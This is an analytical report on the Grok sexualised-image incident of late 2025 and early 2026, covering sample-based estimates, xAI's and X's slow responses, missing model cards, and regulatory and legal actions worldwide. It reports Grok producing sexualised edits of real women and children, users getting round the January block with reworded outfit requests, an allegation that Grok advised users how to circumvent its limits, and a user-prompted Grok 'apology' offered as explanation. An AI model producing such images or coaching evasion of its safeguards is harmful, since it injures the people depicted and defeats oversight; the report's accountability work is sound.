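In May 2025, xAI promised a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. That same month, 404 Media published an article headlined "Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X". *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, cites the article. In August, xAI added a "spicy" mode for adult content to Grok Imagine, its image and video generator. PetaPixel's *xAI's Grok AI Lets Users Create 'Spicy' NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) reported widespread concern about how xAI would handle the inevitable abuse, and noted that the United States had passed a law against sexual deepfakes earlier that year.

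The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, dates the launch of X's new editing feature to December 29, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. The feature made an existing problem much bigger. On December 31 Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and one of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body added to it. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before those posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31. Musk's jokes probably contributed to that fourteenfold rise, but the feature had also launched only two days before them.

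### How many images, and how many of children

Three groups sampled Grok's public images during these weeks.

| Who counted | Images examined | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | December 25 to January 1 | 53% showed people in minimal attire; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger, in any clothing |
| CCDH | 20,000, drawn at random from about 4.6 million | December 29 to January 8 | 65% were sexualised; 0.5% were sexualised and probably showed children |
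| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | January 1 to 7 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |

All three used AI models to sort the pictures and people to check some of the results. Conger and colleagues applied their share to the 4.4 million images and estimated that 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. CCDH counted 12,995 sexualised images out of 20,000, a figure reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH scaled this up to about three million sexualised images of men, women and children.

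The sampling error on that total is small. With a sample of 20,000 images and a share of 65 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 30,000 images. The estimate for children is less precise because it depends on only 101 images, each representing about 231 on X. CCDH's figure of 23,338 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19,000 to 28,000.

Those margins assume that every picture is labelled correctly, and labelling errors are a bigger source of doubt. An AI model or a human reviewer can easily mistake a young adult for a 17-year-old. Bouchaud, who checked the youngest-looking people by hand, found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15 percent of the sample. That is less than a third of CCDH's share, though the two studies used different definitions and their samples overlap by only a few days. Bouchaud's rate would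 still give about 7,000 images if applied to CCDH's total.

Different definitions also explain why the two totals for sexualised images are so far apart. CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, while Conger and colleagues counted only women and described their estimate as conservative. Neither measured whether the people shown had consented. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* noted that some adult performers were asking Grok to undress their own pictures to gain attention. It is therefore fair to summarise CCDH's finding as "three million sexualised images", but not as "three million victims" or "three million illegal images".

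Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and he appealed. The Times used separate data and reached a total of the same order of magnitude, so the general scale does not depend on trusting CCDH.

More extreme material may have circulated elsewhere. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) reported that its researchers had found topless pictures of girls on a dark web forum. The forum's users attributed the pictures to Grok, but they could have been wrong or boasting.

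### From silence to a block

xAI at first said nothing. What circulated instead was an "apology" from Grok for a picture it had made on December 28 of two girls in sexualised clothing, whose ages it put at 12 to 16. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that Grok had written this because a user asked for it. The text included a statement that xAI was reviewing its safeguards, but this was no better as evidence than Grok's explanations of its own behaviour in May 2025.

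The first official responses came on January 3. Musk wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. X's safety account made the same point and threatened suspensions. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM [child sexual abuse material]; no fixes announced* (2026) noted that the account neither apologised for Grok's behaviour nor offered to change it.

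Users should be held responsible for what they ask for, but X was treating Grok's pictures like photos that a user had uploaded, even though its sister company's software had made them and its own bot had posted them. Suspending the user afterwards does little for the person in the picture. A website can usually remove an upload only after it appears, but an image generator can refuse to make the picture.

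X also removed the images inconsistently. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, reported sexualised images of herself, including one based on a photo taken when she was 14. X deleted some and replied that others broke no rules, according to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions*. Of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample, 29 were still on X on January 15.

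X first restricted the tool itself on January 8 or 9 (accounts differ, perhaps because of time zones), when it limited Grok's image features on the platform to paying subscribers. This greatly reduced the number of images, but anyone who paid could still make them. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that verified users had made 22 percent of the images before the change and virtually all of them after it, and criticised X for having "monetized the restriction". Paying users are easier to trace, which may deter some people, but that is a weak safeguard when the system could have declined the request.

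On January 14, with regulators in several countries already investigating, X announced that @grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. This block applied worldwide. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that a second block, on generating such images from scratch, applied only where they were illegal. The editing block came 17 days after the picture of the two girls and 11 days after X had publicly acknowledged the problem. By comparison, in July 2025 xAI had switched off @grok's text replies within a day of the worst antisemitic posts.

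Neither company responded when Conger and colleagues asked for comment. xAI does not appear to have published a post-mortem like the one it wrote in July, or to have explained why the editor accepted these requests and what testing it did before the launch.

### Whether the restrictions worked

The restrictions partly worked on X. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in late December to under 10 percent on January 13 and 14. Those dates are before or on the day of the announcement, so X may have switched on the block early, or subscribers may have been asking for different things. The total number of images also fell.

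After the announcement, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, according to Conger and colleagues. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also reported that the app still undressed real people.

AI Forensics examined about 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of it appeared to involve minors, and the group reported this to the French authorities. Because outsiders cannot draw a random sample of private conversations, the sample is evidence of what Grok would produce but not of how often people asked for it. In early February, less than three weeks after the block, xAI released a major upgrade to its video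 generator (eWeek, *xAI Launches Grok Imagine 1.0 Video Generator Amid Ongoing Safety Controversies*, 2026).

The best evidence on the later period comes from Fontana and colleagues, who had asked X for research access and been refused. They used ten accounts to collect about two million public Grok conversations between February 19 and March 27, and were able to analyse 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526, about 3 percent of those analysed, a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. Only 57 of those users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

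The 3 percent figure is not comparable with the earlier 53 and 65 percent, because the earlier studies counted any revealing picture and this one counted only explicit requests that Grok had fulfilled. Fontana and colleagues had no data from before the restrictions and did not estimate the effect of the restrictions. They also relied largely on one reviewer's judgements, to spare others from the material. But the study shows that the block announced in January was still failing regularly two months later.

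The types of request suggest why. "Bikini" had been one of the most common words in the prompts that Bouchaud collected in December. In the later sample, 54 percent of the successful requests asked for a sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit or a bikini, but only 5 percent asked specifically for swimwear. In 15 percent, users asked for a change of material, such as to sheer fabric. (One request could count in several categories.) X may have mainly blocked the example it named in its announcement, though a change in what users wanted could also explain the difference. Many of the requests also looked harmless as text. "Make the dress shorter" is harmless for a drawing but abusive for a photo of a stranger, so a filter has to check the words, the original picture and the result together.

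A few people were responsible for much of the abuse. Nine accounts made a fifth of the 1,526 requests, and 170 repeat users made more than half. X had threatened to suspend people who misused Grok, and accounts that repeatedly ask a public bot for the same kind of image should be the easiest to find.

IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that such images were still available through Grok. The service hides when users made them, so some may predate the restrictions. In the article, deepfake expert Henry Ajder said that xAI had made some changes but had not reached the standard of other mainstream tools.

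### An image generator without a model card

xAI had announced its image model, Aurora, in December 2024. The Decoder's *xAI's Aurora image model becomes official* (2024) reported that the company advertised its realistic portraits of famous people and planned to let users edit uploaded pictures. Neither Aurora nor Grok Imagine appears ever to have had a model card, and xAI does not appear to have published safety tests for either of them.

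The cards for xAI's language models do not fill this gap. In the Grok 4.1 card, published six weeks before the incident, xAI listed child sexual abuse material among the requests that its input filters reject, but it reported miss rates only for biology and chemistry. Readers could not tell how well the filter for abuse material worked, or whether it checked photos that users wanted to edit. A filter that checked only text could not detect from the prompt "put her in a bikini" that the photo showed a child.

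xAI published its first model card after the incident, for Grok 4.20, in April 2026. In it, xAI noted that the model could create images through Grok Imagine on X and Grok's website, but reported no tests of those images. The Grok 4.5 card, published in July, has a section on child safety, but xAI describes that model as one that accepts images as input, works mainly in text and was not yet available on X.

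xAI may not have broken a promise by omitting a card for its image generator. xAI says only that it publishes cards for its "frontier models", and a specialised image generator arguably falls outside both that term and the Seoul definition of frontier AI. OpenAI nevertheless publishes a safety report for its own image system. In *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, OpenAI describes one check that can block a request and another that examines the finished picture before the user sees it. Such a report does not prevent abuse, and Indicator noted that people had also used OpenAI's and Google's chatbots to make sexualised images without consent. It does give outsiders something to test. xAI's users had no comparable description of what was supposed to stop Grok.

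### Outside the framework, or a failure of it

xAI could reasonably argue that the incident had little to do with its safety framework. The framework was mostly about mass casualties and loss of control, and neither of its numerical limits measured images. Even the clause on shutting down a system applies only where leaving it running would make a "catastrophic event" more likely. On this reading, Grok caused serious harm of a kind that the framework was never meant to prevent, and the proper criticism is that xAI had no equivalent policy for its image tools.

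This defence is sound for the numerical limits and for most images of adults, but much weaker for images of children. In the December framework, xAI (2025) kept its basic policy of refusing requests that show clear intent to commit seriously harmful crimes. A request to sexualise a photo of a young child fits that description in most countries. xAI promised only to train and instruct its models to refuse, so individual failures do not prove a breach. But if CCDH's estimate is roughly right, the safeguard failed thousands of times in 11 days, with users who were not trying to get round it.

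The clause on monitoring Grok on X and responding rapidly covers only risks like those in the framework, so on a strict reading, xAI again did not breach it. But the case casts serious doubt on whether the monitoring works. The images were public on a platform that xAI owned, and victims were complaining in the same threads. Any monitoring team would have seen them. X knew about the images by January 3 at the latest, but took five or six more days to restrict the tool at all.

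The failure was probably in xAI's response rather than its detection. xAI had the means to stop the images, as its later restrictions showed, but at first it chose to warn users instead. A company can have good reasons to respond more slowly to bikini pictures than to a weapons threat. But a weapons threat would probably appear in a private conversation, and xAI acknowledged in its framework that private use makes outside reports less useful. There is little reason to expect xAI to act quickly on hidden evidence if it was slow to act on evidence that was public and unmistakable.

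Another of xAI's promises comes closer to covering the images. AI Forensics argued that xAI, by signing the safety chapter of the EU code of practice, had committed itself to identifying risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. But a company can identify a risk without preventing it. The code applies to general-purpose models, so xAI could also dispute whether it covers an image generator, though Grok took the requests and posted the results.

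xAI had written in December that it would update its framework "before major new capabilities are launched, and in response to incidents". The December text does not mention image editing, which reached X that same week, and the next version took effect on June 30, almost six months after the incident. In it xAI (2026) acknowledged that severe harms may affect "fundamental rights" and said that it may assess risks beyond its four main areas. None of the four is sexual imagery, so xAI has still not committed itself to testing its image tools for it before a release.

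## What governments and regulators did about Grok

xAI had promised very little about images, but laws on child abuse material, privacy and consumer deception apply whatever a company has promised. Authorities in Asia, Europe and North America used such laws against Grok or the companies behind it, mostly from January 2026. The table gives the latest position established for each action by early December 2026.

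| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Law | Action and date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Replies insulting the president and others | Internet law No. 5651 | Court blocked about 50 posts, July 9, 2025 | Grok itself stayed available |
| Indonesia | Sexualised images | Rules for operators of electronic systems | Blocked Grok, January 10, 2026 | Lifted with conditions, February 1 |
| Malaysia | Sexualised images | Communications and Multimedia Act | Restricted Grok, January 11, 2026 | Lifted January 23 |
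| India | Sexualised images | Information Technology Act | Ministry's 72-hour notice to X, January 2, 2026 | X removed posts and accounts |
| United Kingdom | Sexualised images | Online Safety Act | Ofcom opened an investigation of X, January 12, 2026 | Outcome not established |
| European Union | Sexualised images | Digital Services Act | Commission opened proceedings against X, January 26, 2026 | Open |
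| Ireland | Training data; later, sexualised images | EU data protection law | Inquiries opened April 2025 and February 2026 | Outcome not established |
| United Kingdom | Sexualised images | UK data protection law | Investigation of X and xAI, February 3, 2026 | Outcome not established |
| France | X's algorithms, Holocaust denial, sexualised images | Criminal law | Search of X's Paris office, February 3, 2026 | Outcome not established |
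| California | Sexualised images | Criminal, civil and unfair competition law | Investigation January 14, cease-and-desist letter January 16, 2026 | No lawsuit established |
| Arizona | Sexualised images | State law | Investigation, January 2026 | Outcome not established |
| Baltimore | Sexualised images | City consumer protection ordinance | Lawsuit, March 24, 2026 | Outcome not established |
| Virginia and Oregon | Sexualised images | State consumer protection laws | Separate lawsuits, November 23, 2026 | Newly filed |
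| New Mexico | Sexualised images | Unfair Practices Act and public nuisance | Lawsuit, December 1, 2026 | No answer from the defendants by December 3 |

### Blocking orders

Turkey acted first, the day after Grok's worst antisemitic posts. An Ankara court blocked replies that prosecutors considered insulting to President Erdoğan, the country's founder Atatürk and religious values. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, and a chatbot could break that law with criticism that would be ordinary elsewhere, so the order is weak evidence that Grok was unsafe.

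The blocks of January 2026 had a stronger basis. Indonesia cut off Grok on January 10, Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines within a week. All three acted after X had limited image editing on the platform to paying subscribers without changing the tool itself. On January 14, X announced a worldwide block on edits that undress real people. The bans may have hastened that decision, but several other governments were pressing X in the same few days, so no single government can be credited with it.

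A government can block a service quickly, without first proving a case in court. But a block also removes every lawful use of the service, and anyone with a virtual private network can get round it. It is mainly useful for bargaining, and here all three governments settled early, restoring access by February 1 after X gave assurances about its safeguards. Fontana and colleagues found Grok still making intimate images of real people on X in the following weeks. Their sample does not show how many came from the three countries, but it suggests that the assurances were less reliable than they seemed.

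### Platform law in Europe, Britain and India

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms such as X to identify the serious risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content, and to take reasonable measures against those risks. They must also assess a new feature before introducing it if it is likely to change those risks substantially. On January 26, 2026, the European Commission opened formal proceedings to establish whether X had met these requirements for Grok.

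To win, the Commission must show that Grok's features belonged to X's service or a related system, and that X failed to properly assess or reduce the risks. Much depends on the first point. The Commission does not need to prove that each picture was illegal.

In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) examined the risk reports that X has filed under the Act. X did not mention or assess Grok as a risk in any of its three annual reports. Vergnolle studied the corporate and technical links between X and Grok and found that X's owner offers Grok in three variants. She concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have included it in the reports.

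She also found that X had treated protecting minors mainly as a matter of age checks and children's access to the platform. This leaves out children who have never used X but whose photos somebody else posts there. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item".

Vergnolle is arguing for tough enforcement, and a court could read "related system" more narrowly than she does. X could argue that Grok is a separate product that another company develops. That defence would be reasonable for Grok's own app and website, but it looks weak for the @grok account, which answers posts on X and publishes its pictures there. Whatever the right legal conclusion, Grok is absent from the reports.

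The DSA allows fines of up to 6 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has already used the law against X once, though not over Grok. The €120 million fine of December 2025 concerned X's blue checkmarks, which regulators considered a deceptive design that exposed users to scams (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). X and Musk asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Meanwhile, X offered changes to end the infringements, and the EU accepted the offer on July 15 (Boursorama, 2026, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*).

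The checkmark investigation took two years. At the same pace, a decision on Grok would come in early 2028, and an appeal could add years. Vergnolle treated the case as still open on December 3, 2026. She warned that if the Commission cannot secure real consequences over child abuse images, which are the most clearly illegal material, it will struggle with contested subjects such as disinformation.

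#### Ofcom and the chatbot gap

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its investigation of X on January 12. Under the Online Safety Act, platforms must assess the risk that users will meet illegal content, take steps to prevent it and remove it quickly once they know about it. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Ofcom investigated X and not xAI because the Online Safety Act does not cover every chatbot. The Act mainly regulates services where users can encounter one another's content, and a private conversation between one person and a chatbot may not count. It could therefore cover a picture that @grok posted in a thread but not the same picture shown to a single user in the app. X's January restrictions similarly did not cover Grok's app and website.

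#### India's threat to remove immunity

On January 2, India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about the images. The ministry had leverage because Indian law gives platforms immunity for content their users post only if they take care to deal with illegal material. If X lost that immunity, the company and its staff could be liable for content on the site. Indian officials later said that X had admitted mistakes, blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts.

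The letter got a quick result, although a rule about immunity for users' posts is poorly suited to pictures that the company's own software made.

### The EU's ban on "nudification" apps

Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Legislators added the ban through an amending law that took effect in July, six months after the Grok images made the subject urgent.

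The ban does not apply to the Grok incident of December 2025 and January 2026, which predates it. Any EU penalty for that incident has to come from older law, chiefly the DSA. Future violations could bring the AI Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, which are for prohibited practices. A case against an app sold for undressing people would be easy to make, but Grok is a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses, so a case against it would probably depend on how good its safeguards are.

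Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or only needed to enforce the ones it had. Her doubt is reasonable about X, since the DSA already required it to deal with such images. But the DSA case concerns a platform's duties, while the ban applies to the AI system and its supplier. The ban should therefore more easily cover Grok's own app and website, where X's restrictions had the least effect.

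### Data protection

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises X for most of the EU because X's European headquarters is in Dublin. It took X to court in August 2024 over the use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between May and August that year. In April 2025 the Commission opened a broader inquiry into Grok's training data. It opened another on the sexualised images in February 2026, two weeks after the UK's Information Commissioner began its own investigation of X and xAI.

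Under data protection law, a photo of a recognisable person is personal data, and a company that alters it is processing that data. The company needs a lawful basis for doing so and must build protection into the product from the start. A regulator can therefore act for an adult shown in a bikini without proving that the picture is obscene or criminal. This makes the law well suited to the many images that were humiliating but not clearly illegal under other laws.

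X could argue that the user decided what to do with the photo and that the company only supplied a tool. That argument is stronger for photo-editing software on a person's own computer than for a service in which the company's model makes the picture on the company's servers and its bot publishes it. The maximum fine under EU law is 4 percent of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

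### The criminal inquiry in France

Paris prosecutors began investigating X in 2025 over its recommendation algorithms. They widened the inquiry that November after Grok denied in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been built for murder, and again in January 2026 over sexual deepfakes. On February 3 they searched X's Paris office and summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews in April.

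The suspected offences include complicity in possessing and distributing child abuse images, and denial of crimes against humanity. Complicity is much harder to prove than a breach of the DSA, for which it can be enough that X did not assess a risk with proper care. Prosecutors must show that someone knowingly helped another person to commit a crime, which a careless launch alone would not establish.

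This may be why motive matters so much to the prosecutors. Le Monde reported in March 2026, in an article Vergnolle links to, that they suspected Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value. The report describes a suspicion rather than a charge. Musk's bikini pictures of December 31 are public evidence that he was amused by the trend, but they fall well short of proving a plan.

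X denied wrongdoing and described the search as a threat to free speech, while Musk called it a political attack. Their complaint has some merit for the part of the inquiry that examines how the platform's algorithms rank political posts, but it is hard to apply to the part about sexual pictures of children.

### Letters and investigations in the American states

California was the first state to act. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation on January 14 and called Grok's role in the images "shocking", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). Two days later, he ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing sexualised images of children, according to Axios' *California orders Musk's xAI to stop allowing fake sexualized images of minors* (2026).

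California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* lists "facilitating or aiding and abetting" the creation of sexual images of people who did not consent among the conduct that breaks the law. The letter is a formal warning, not a court order. The department cited the state's criminal law on child abuse material, a civil law on sexual deepfakes and its unfair competition law. Under this aggressive legal theory, xAI could be liable for helping its users, which counters X's position that the users were responsible.

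Attorneys general from 35 states, territories and the District of Columbia jointly wrote to xAI in late January. They asked how the company would stop Grok from making such images, remove those it had already made and act against the users responsible, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*. They also wanted every X user to be able to decide whether Grok could edit their content. This would have gone further than anything X had announced, because it would protect a photo however a user worded the request.

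The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* lists signatories from both parties, including Utah, Kansas and Oklahoma as well as New York and Washington. Virginia, Oregon and New Mexico, the three states that later sued, also signed. The Arizona Attorney General's Office, another signatory, opened its own investigation and invited victims to come forward.

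### Why the states sued under consumer law

Baltimore sued xAI over deepfakes on March 24, becoming the largest city to do so, and accused the company of promoting Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people (Insurance Journal, 2026). Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23, and New Mexico sued on December 1. All four relied on consumer protection law, which was central to New Mexico's case.

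The choice to allege deception is partly tactical. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, protects online services from most liability for what other people post. That protection is weaker here because xAI's own system made the pictures, but xAI could still argue that the user's photo and instruction were the real source. A deception claim avoids much of this dispute because it concerns what xAI told the public about its own product.

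The City of Baltimore (2026) alleged in its complaint that xAI's published rules against nonconsensual sexual content were "deceptive misrepresentations" because the defendants were themselves violating them through Grok. On this view, a company misleads its customers if it sets a safety rule for users and then sells a product that violates it.

#### Virginia and Oregon

Oregon and Virginia filed separate but coordinated cases against SpaceX, X and the AI subsidiary, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. They mainly accuse the companies of deliberately leaving out safeguards that other developers use and of lying about the safeguards they had. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) quotes Attorney General Dan Rayfield as saying that SpaceX "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards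 in place".

Virginia alleges that Musk led a decision to build a strategy on sexual content to set a lagging product apart from its rivals, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). The state points to the marketing of "spicy mode" and of Grok's "rebellious streak". This marketing shows that xAI wanted a reputation for permissiveness, but not that executives wanted pictures of children. Because sexual content involving consenting adults is legal, the state will need internal documents to show that executives wanted illegal content.

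Some of Virginia's evidence comes from xAI's published system prompts. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that the complaint cites an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean a person is underage. A developer could have sensible reasons for such lines, since an overly cautious chatbot may refuse a question about a girls' football team, but they are much harder to defend in a product that edits strangers' photos.

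xAI began publishing its prompts in May 2025 as a remedy for unauthorised edits, and a state has now used them against it in court. The case is still a better argument for publishing prompts than against it, because an outsider could have objected to those lines before December, and xAI had said it wanted such feedback. Other developers may nevertheless conclude that it is safer to publish nothing.

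To prove deception, the states must show that the companies' statements were false or misleading. Virginia singles out X's January announcement about stopping Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes, when Grok's app and website still allowed it. X could reply that the announcement covered only @grok on X. But most people would have understood it more broadly, and a statement can mislead without being literally false. Fontana and colleagues' study may be better evidence for the states, because it found failures on X itself after the announcement.

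The Record reports a further allegation that Grok can still make such images and "even advises users how to circumvent" its limits. If the states show this in court, the companies will find it hard to call the problem a brief lapse.

Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation, an order against further violations and the surrender of any profits from them. The total penalty depends almost entirely on how a court counts violations. If each misleading statement is one violation, ten statements would cost $25,000. The Attorney General says in a list of press releases that the company misled "millions of Virginians" with accounts on X. One violation for each of a million people would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion.

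#### New Mexico's case against Musk

New Mexico's 83-page complaint of December 1 names Musk personally as a defendant. *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (Faisal, 2026) lists the other defendants as X.AI Corp., X Corp., X Payments, SpaceX and SpaceX Super Intelligence. The case, number D-101-CV-2026-03299, is in the First Judicial District Court in Santa Fe.

MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026) quotes the central allegation, that Grok made sexual material "depicting real children living in the State". The state says it knows of dozens of images of New Mexican adults and children. That is far fewer than the estimates for all of X, but it may be stronger evidence, because a court can examine a particular picture of an identified child, whereas the estimates depend on samples and judgements about age.

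New Mexico also alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned xAI and Musk that Grok was prone to making this material, sometimes unprompted, and that managers dismissed or ignored them. If true, this would be the most damaging part of the case, because it would mean that xAI decided to accept the abuse rather than failed to foresee it. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) points out that the state's announcement does not give dates for the warnings. A warning from before the December launch would be much stronger evidence than one from mid-January.

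New Mexico also accuses the companies of failing to enforce age checks and of training Grok on children's photos and personal data from X, according to The Express Tribune's *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026). The headline mistakenly names the country instead of the state.

New Mexico is seeking the companies' profits, a permanent ban on the practices and $5,000 for each wilful violation of its Unfair Practices Act. It also asks the court to treat Grok's output as a public nuisance and order steps to end it. If each image counted as one violation, the penalties for fifty images would total $250,000, a very small sum for SpaceX. A court-enforced order requiring specific safeguards could matter much more than the money.

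### The companies' defence

xAI responded to the Virginia and Oregon suits by saying that "bad actors" had misused its image tool, that it had promptly tightened its protections, and that people who create such material should face prosecution. Rankin quotes the company calling sexual content involving minors "abhorrent". Maruf reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* that xAI also sued a user in July for allegedly turning ordinary photographs into sexually explicit images, in breach of its terms of service.

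Going after such users is right, and few AI companies have done it, but it is an incomplete defence. The number of bad actors who succeeded depended on what the tool allowed, and X took longer to block the edits than "promptly" suggests.

In January Musk said he knew of no nude pictures of minors made by Grok, and put the number at "literally zero", according to The Express Tribune. He added that Grok refuses illegal requests and obeys local law. His denial covered only nude images, while researchers had mostly counted images of children in underwear, swimwear or sexual poses, so his statement and their figures could both be accurate. New Mexico now alleges that there were pornographic images as well. If the state proves this, it would contradict his claim that Grok had made none, though not necessarily his claim that he knew of none.

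#### Free speech

In their public response to these suits, the companies have not relied on the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. They may yet do so, because xAI invoked it in the spring of 2026 when it sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems. Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* quotes xAI's argument in the complaint that the law would make it "abandon its disinterested pursuit of truth" and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. xAI also argued that the law imposes burdensome requirements far beyond Colorado, according to News From The States.

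The argument that Grok's answers are xAI's speech, and that a state dictating them is a censor, is a serious one when it concerns political answers. It would help xAI less over the images, because calling Grok's output its own speech would make it harder for the company to say that the pictures came from its users and that Section 230 therefore protects it.

The law also differs by type of image. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated child pornography that involved no real child, but it set apart altered photos of real children because these can harm the child shown. New Mexico's emphasis on real children living in the state fits that distinction. Images of adults in bikinis are a harder case, since much of that material is lawful speech when the person shown has consented. Deception claims have the best chance there, because the First Amendment gives little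 protection to a company that misleads customers about its product.

### Washington as a customer and an ally

The US federal government was buying Grok while states and foreign regulators were building cases. On July 14, 2025, six days after Grok called itself MechaHitler, the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received contracts with the same ceiling. In September, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for civilian agencies, arranged for them to buy Grok for 42 cents per agency until March 2027.

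Sixteen members of Congress had already written to xAI about Grok's antisemitic posts when Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in September 2025. She questioned the department's award to xAI, citing those posts and Grok's record of false information. On January 12, 2026, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Hegseth nonetheless announced that Grok would join the department's networks later that month.

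These purchases don't show that Grok is safe, because an agency can add its own filters and limit the model to its staff, who have little reason to ask for the pictures that caused the scandal. But a large customer can demand test results that a regulator might need years to obtain. When the Defense Department announced its award, xAI had not published a model card for Grok 4 or finished its safety framework. If the department asked for test results privately, it did not tell the public.

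The federal government has also taken the companies' side in court. In September 2026, the Department of Justice announced in *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) that it had asked to support X and Musk against the EU's decision on the checkmarks. Cook and Chan noted that the department had intervened for a Musk company two months earlier, in a civil rights suit over gas turbines at an xAI data centre in Mississippi. Neither case concerns what Grok produces, but the intervention in Europe makes it politically harder for the Commission to rule against X again, and its next such ruling could be the one on Grok.

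### The safety framework in enforcement

The actions in the table concern what Grok produced, whose data it used and what the companies told consumers about their safeguards. No authority appears to have brought a case over xAI's safety framework, its missing or late model cards, or its release of models that exceeded the company's own limit on lying.

California's attorney general, who alone can enforce the TFAIA, relied on other statutes when he wrote to xAI on January 16. He was right to, because the images were not a catastrophe as the TFAIA defines it. But the later delays to the model cards for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 do fall within the law's subject, and his office appears to have taken no public action on them.

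The DSA case is the closest in substance to xAI's safety commitments. The Commission is investigating whether X assessed a feature's risks before introducing it, as xAI promised to do in Seoul and in its framework. However, the DSA duty applies to X as a platform and concerns risks to its users and to society. A ruling against X would not establish whether xAI tested Grok properly for biological weapons risks. The AI Act and its code of practice would be the natural basis for that inquiry, since xAI signed the code's safety chapter.

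Governments could also act under American consumer law. Baltimore and Virginia argue that a company deceives the public when it describes safeguards it does not have. A state could make the same argument about the instruction against deceiving users, which xAI described in its framework but left out of Grok 4 Fast. That case would be harder to win, because few customers read a safety framework before they use a chatbot, and xAI disclosed the discrepancy itself.

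## How outside bodies rate xAI

Several outside groups have judged xAI's safety practices as a whole, but no authority has yet done so. Some groups grade the company on its policies, model cards and other disclosures, while others test how Grok behaves. A developer could do well on one kind of assessment and badly on the other, but xAI has done badly on both. However, some of the grades rest on old evidence, and one may depend partly on whether xAI filled in a form.

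### The AI Safety Index

The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the fourth edition since 2024 and covers nine companies. The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains from public documents and a voluntary company survey. Seven outside experts, mostly professors of computer science or AI governance, then give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best. Each expert decides how much each indicator counts. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades.

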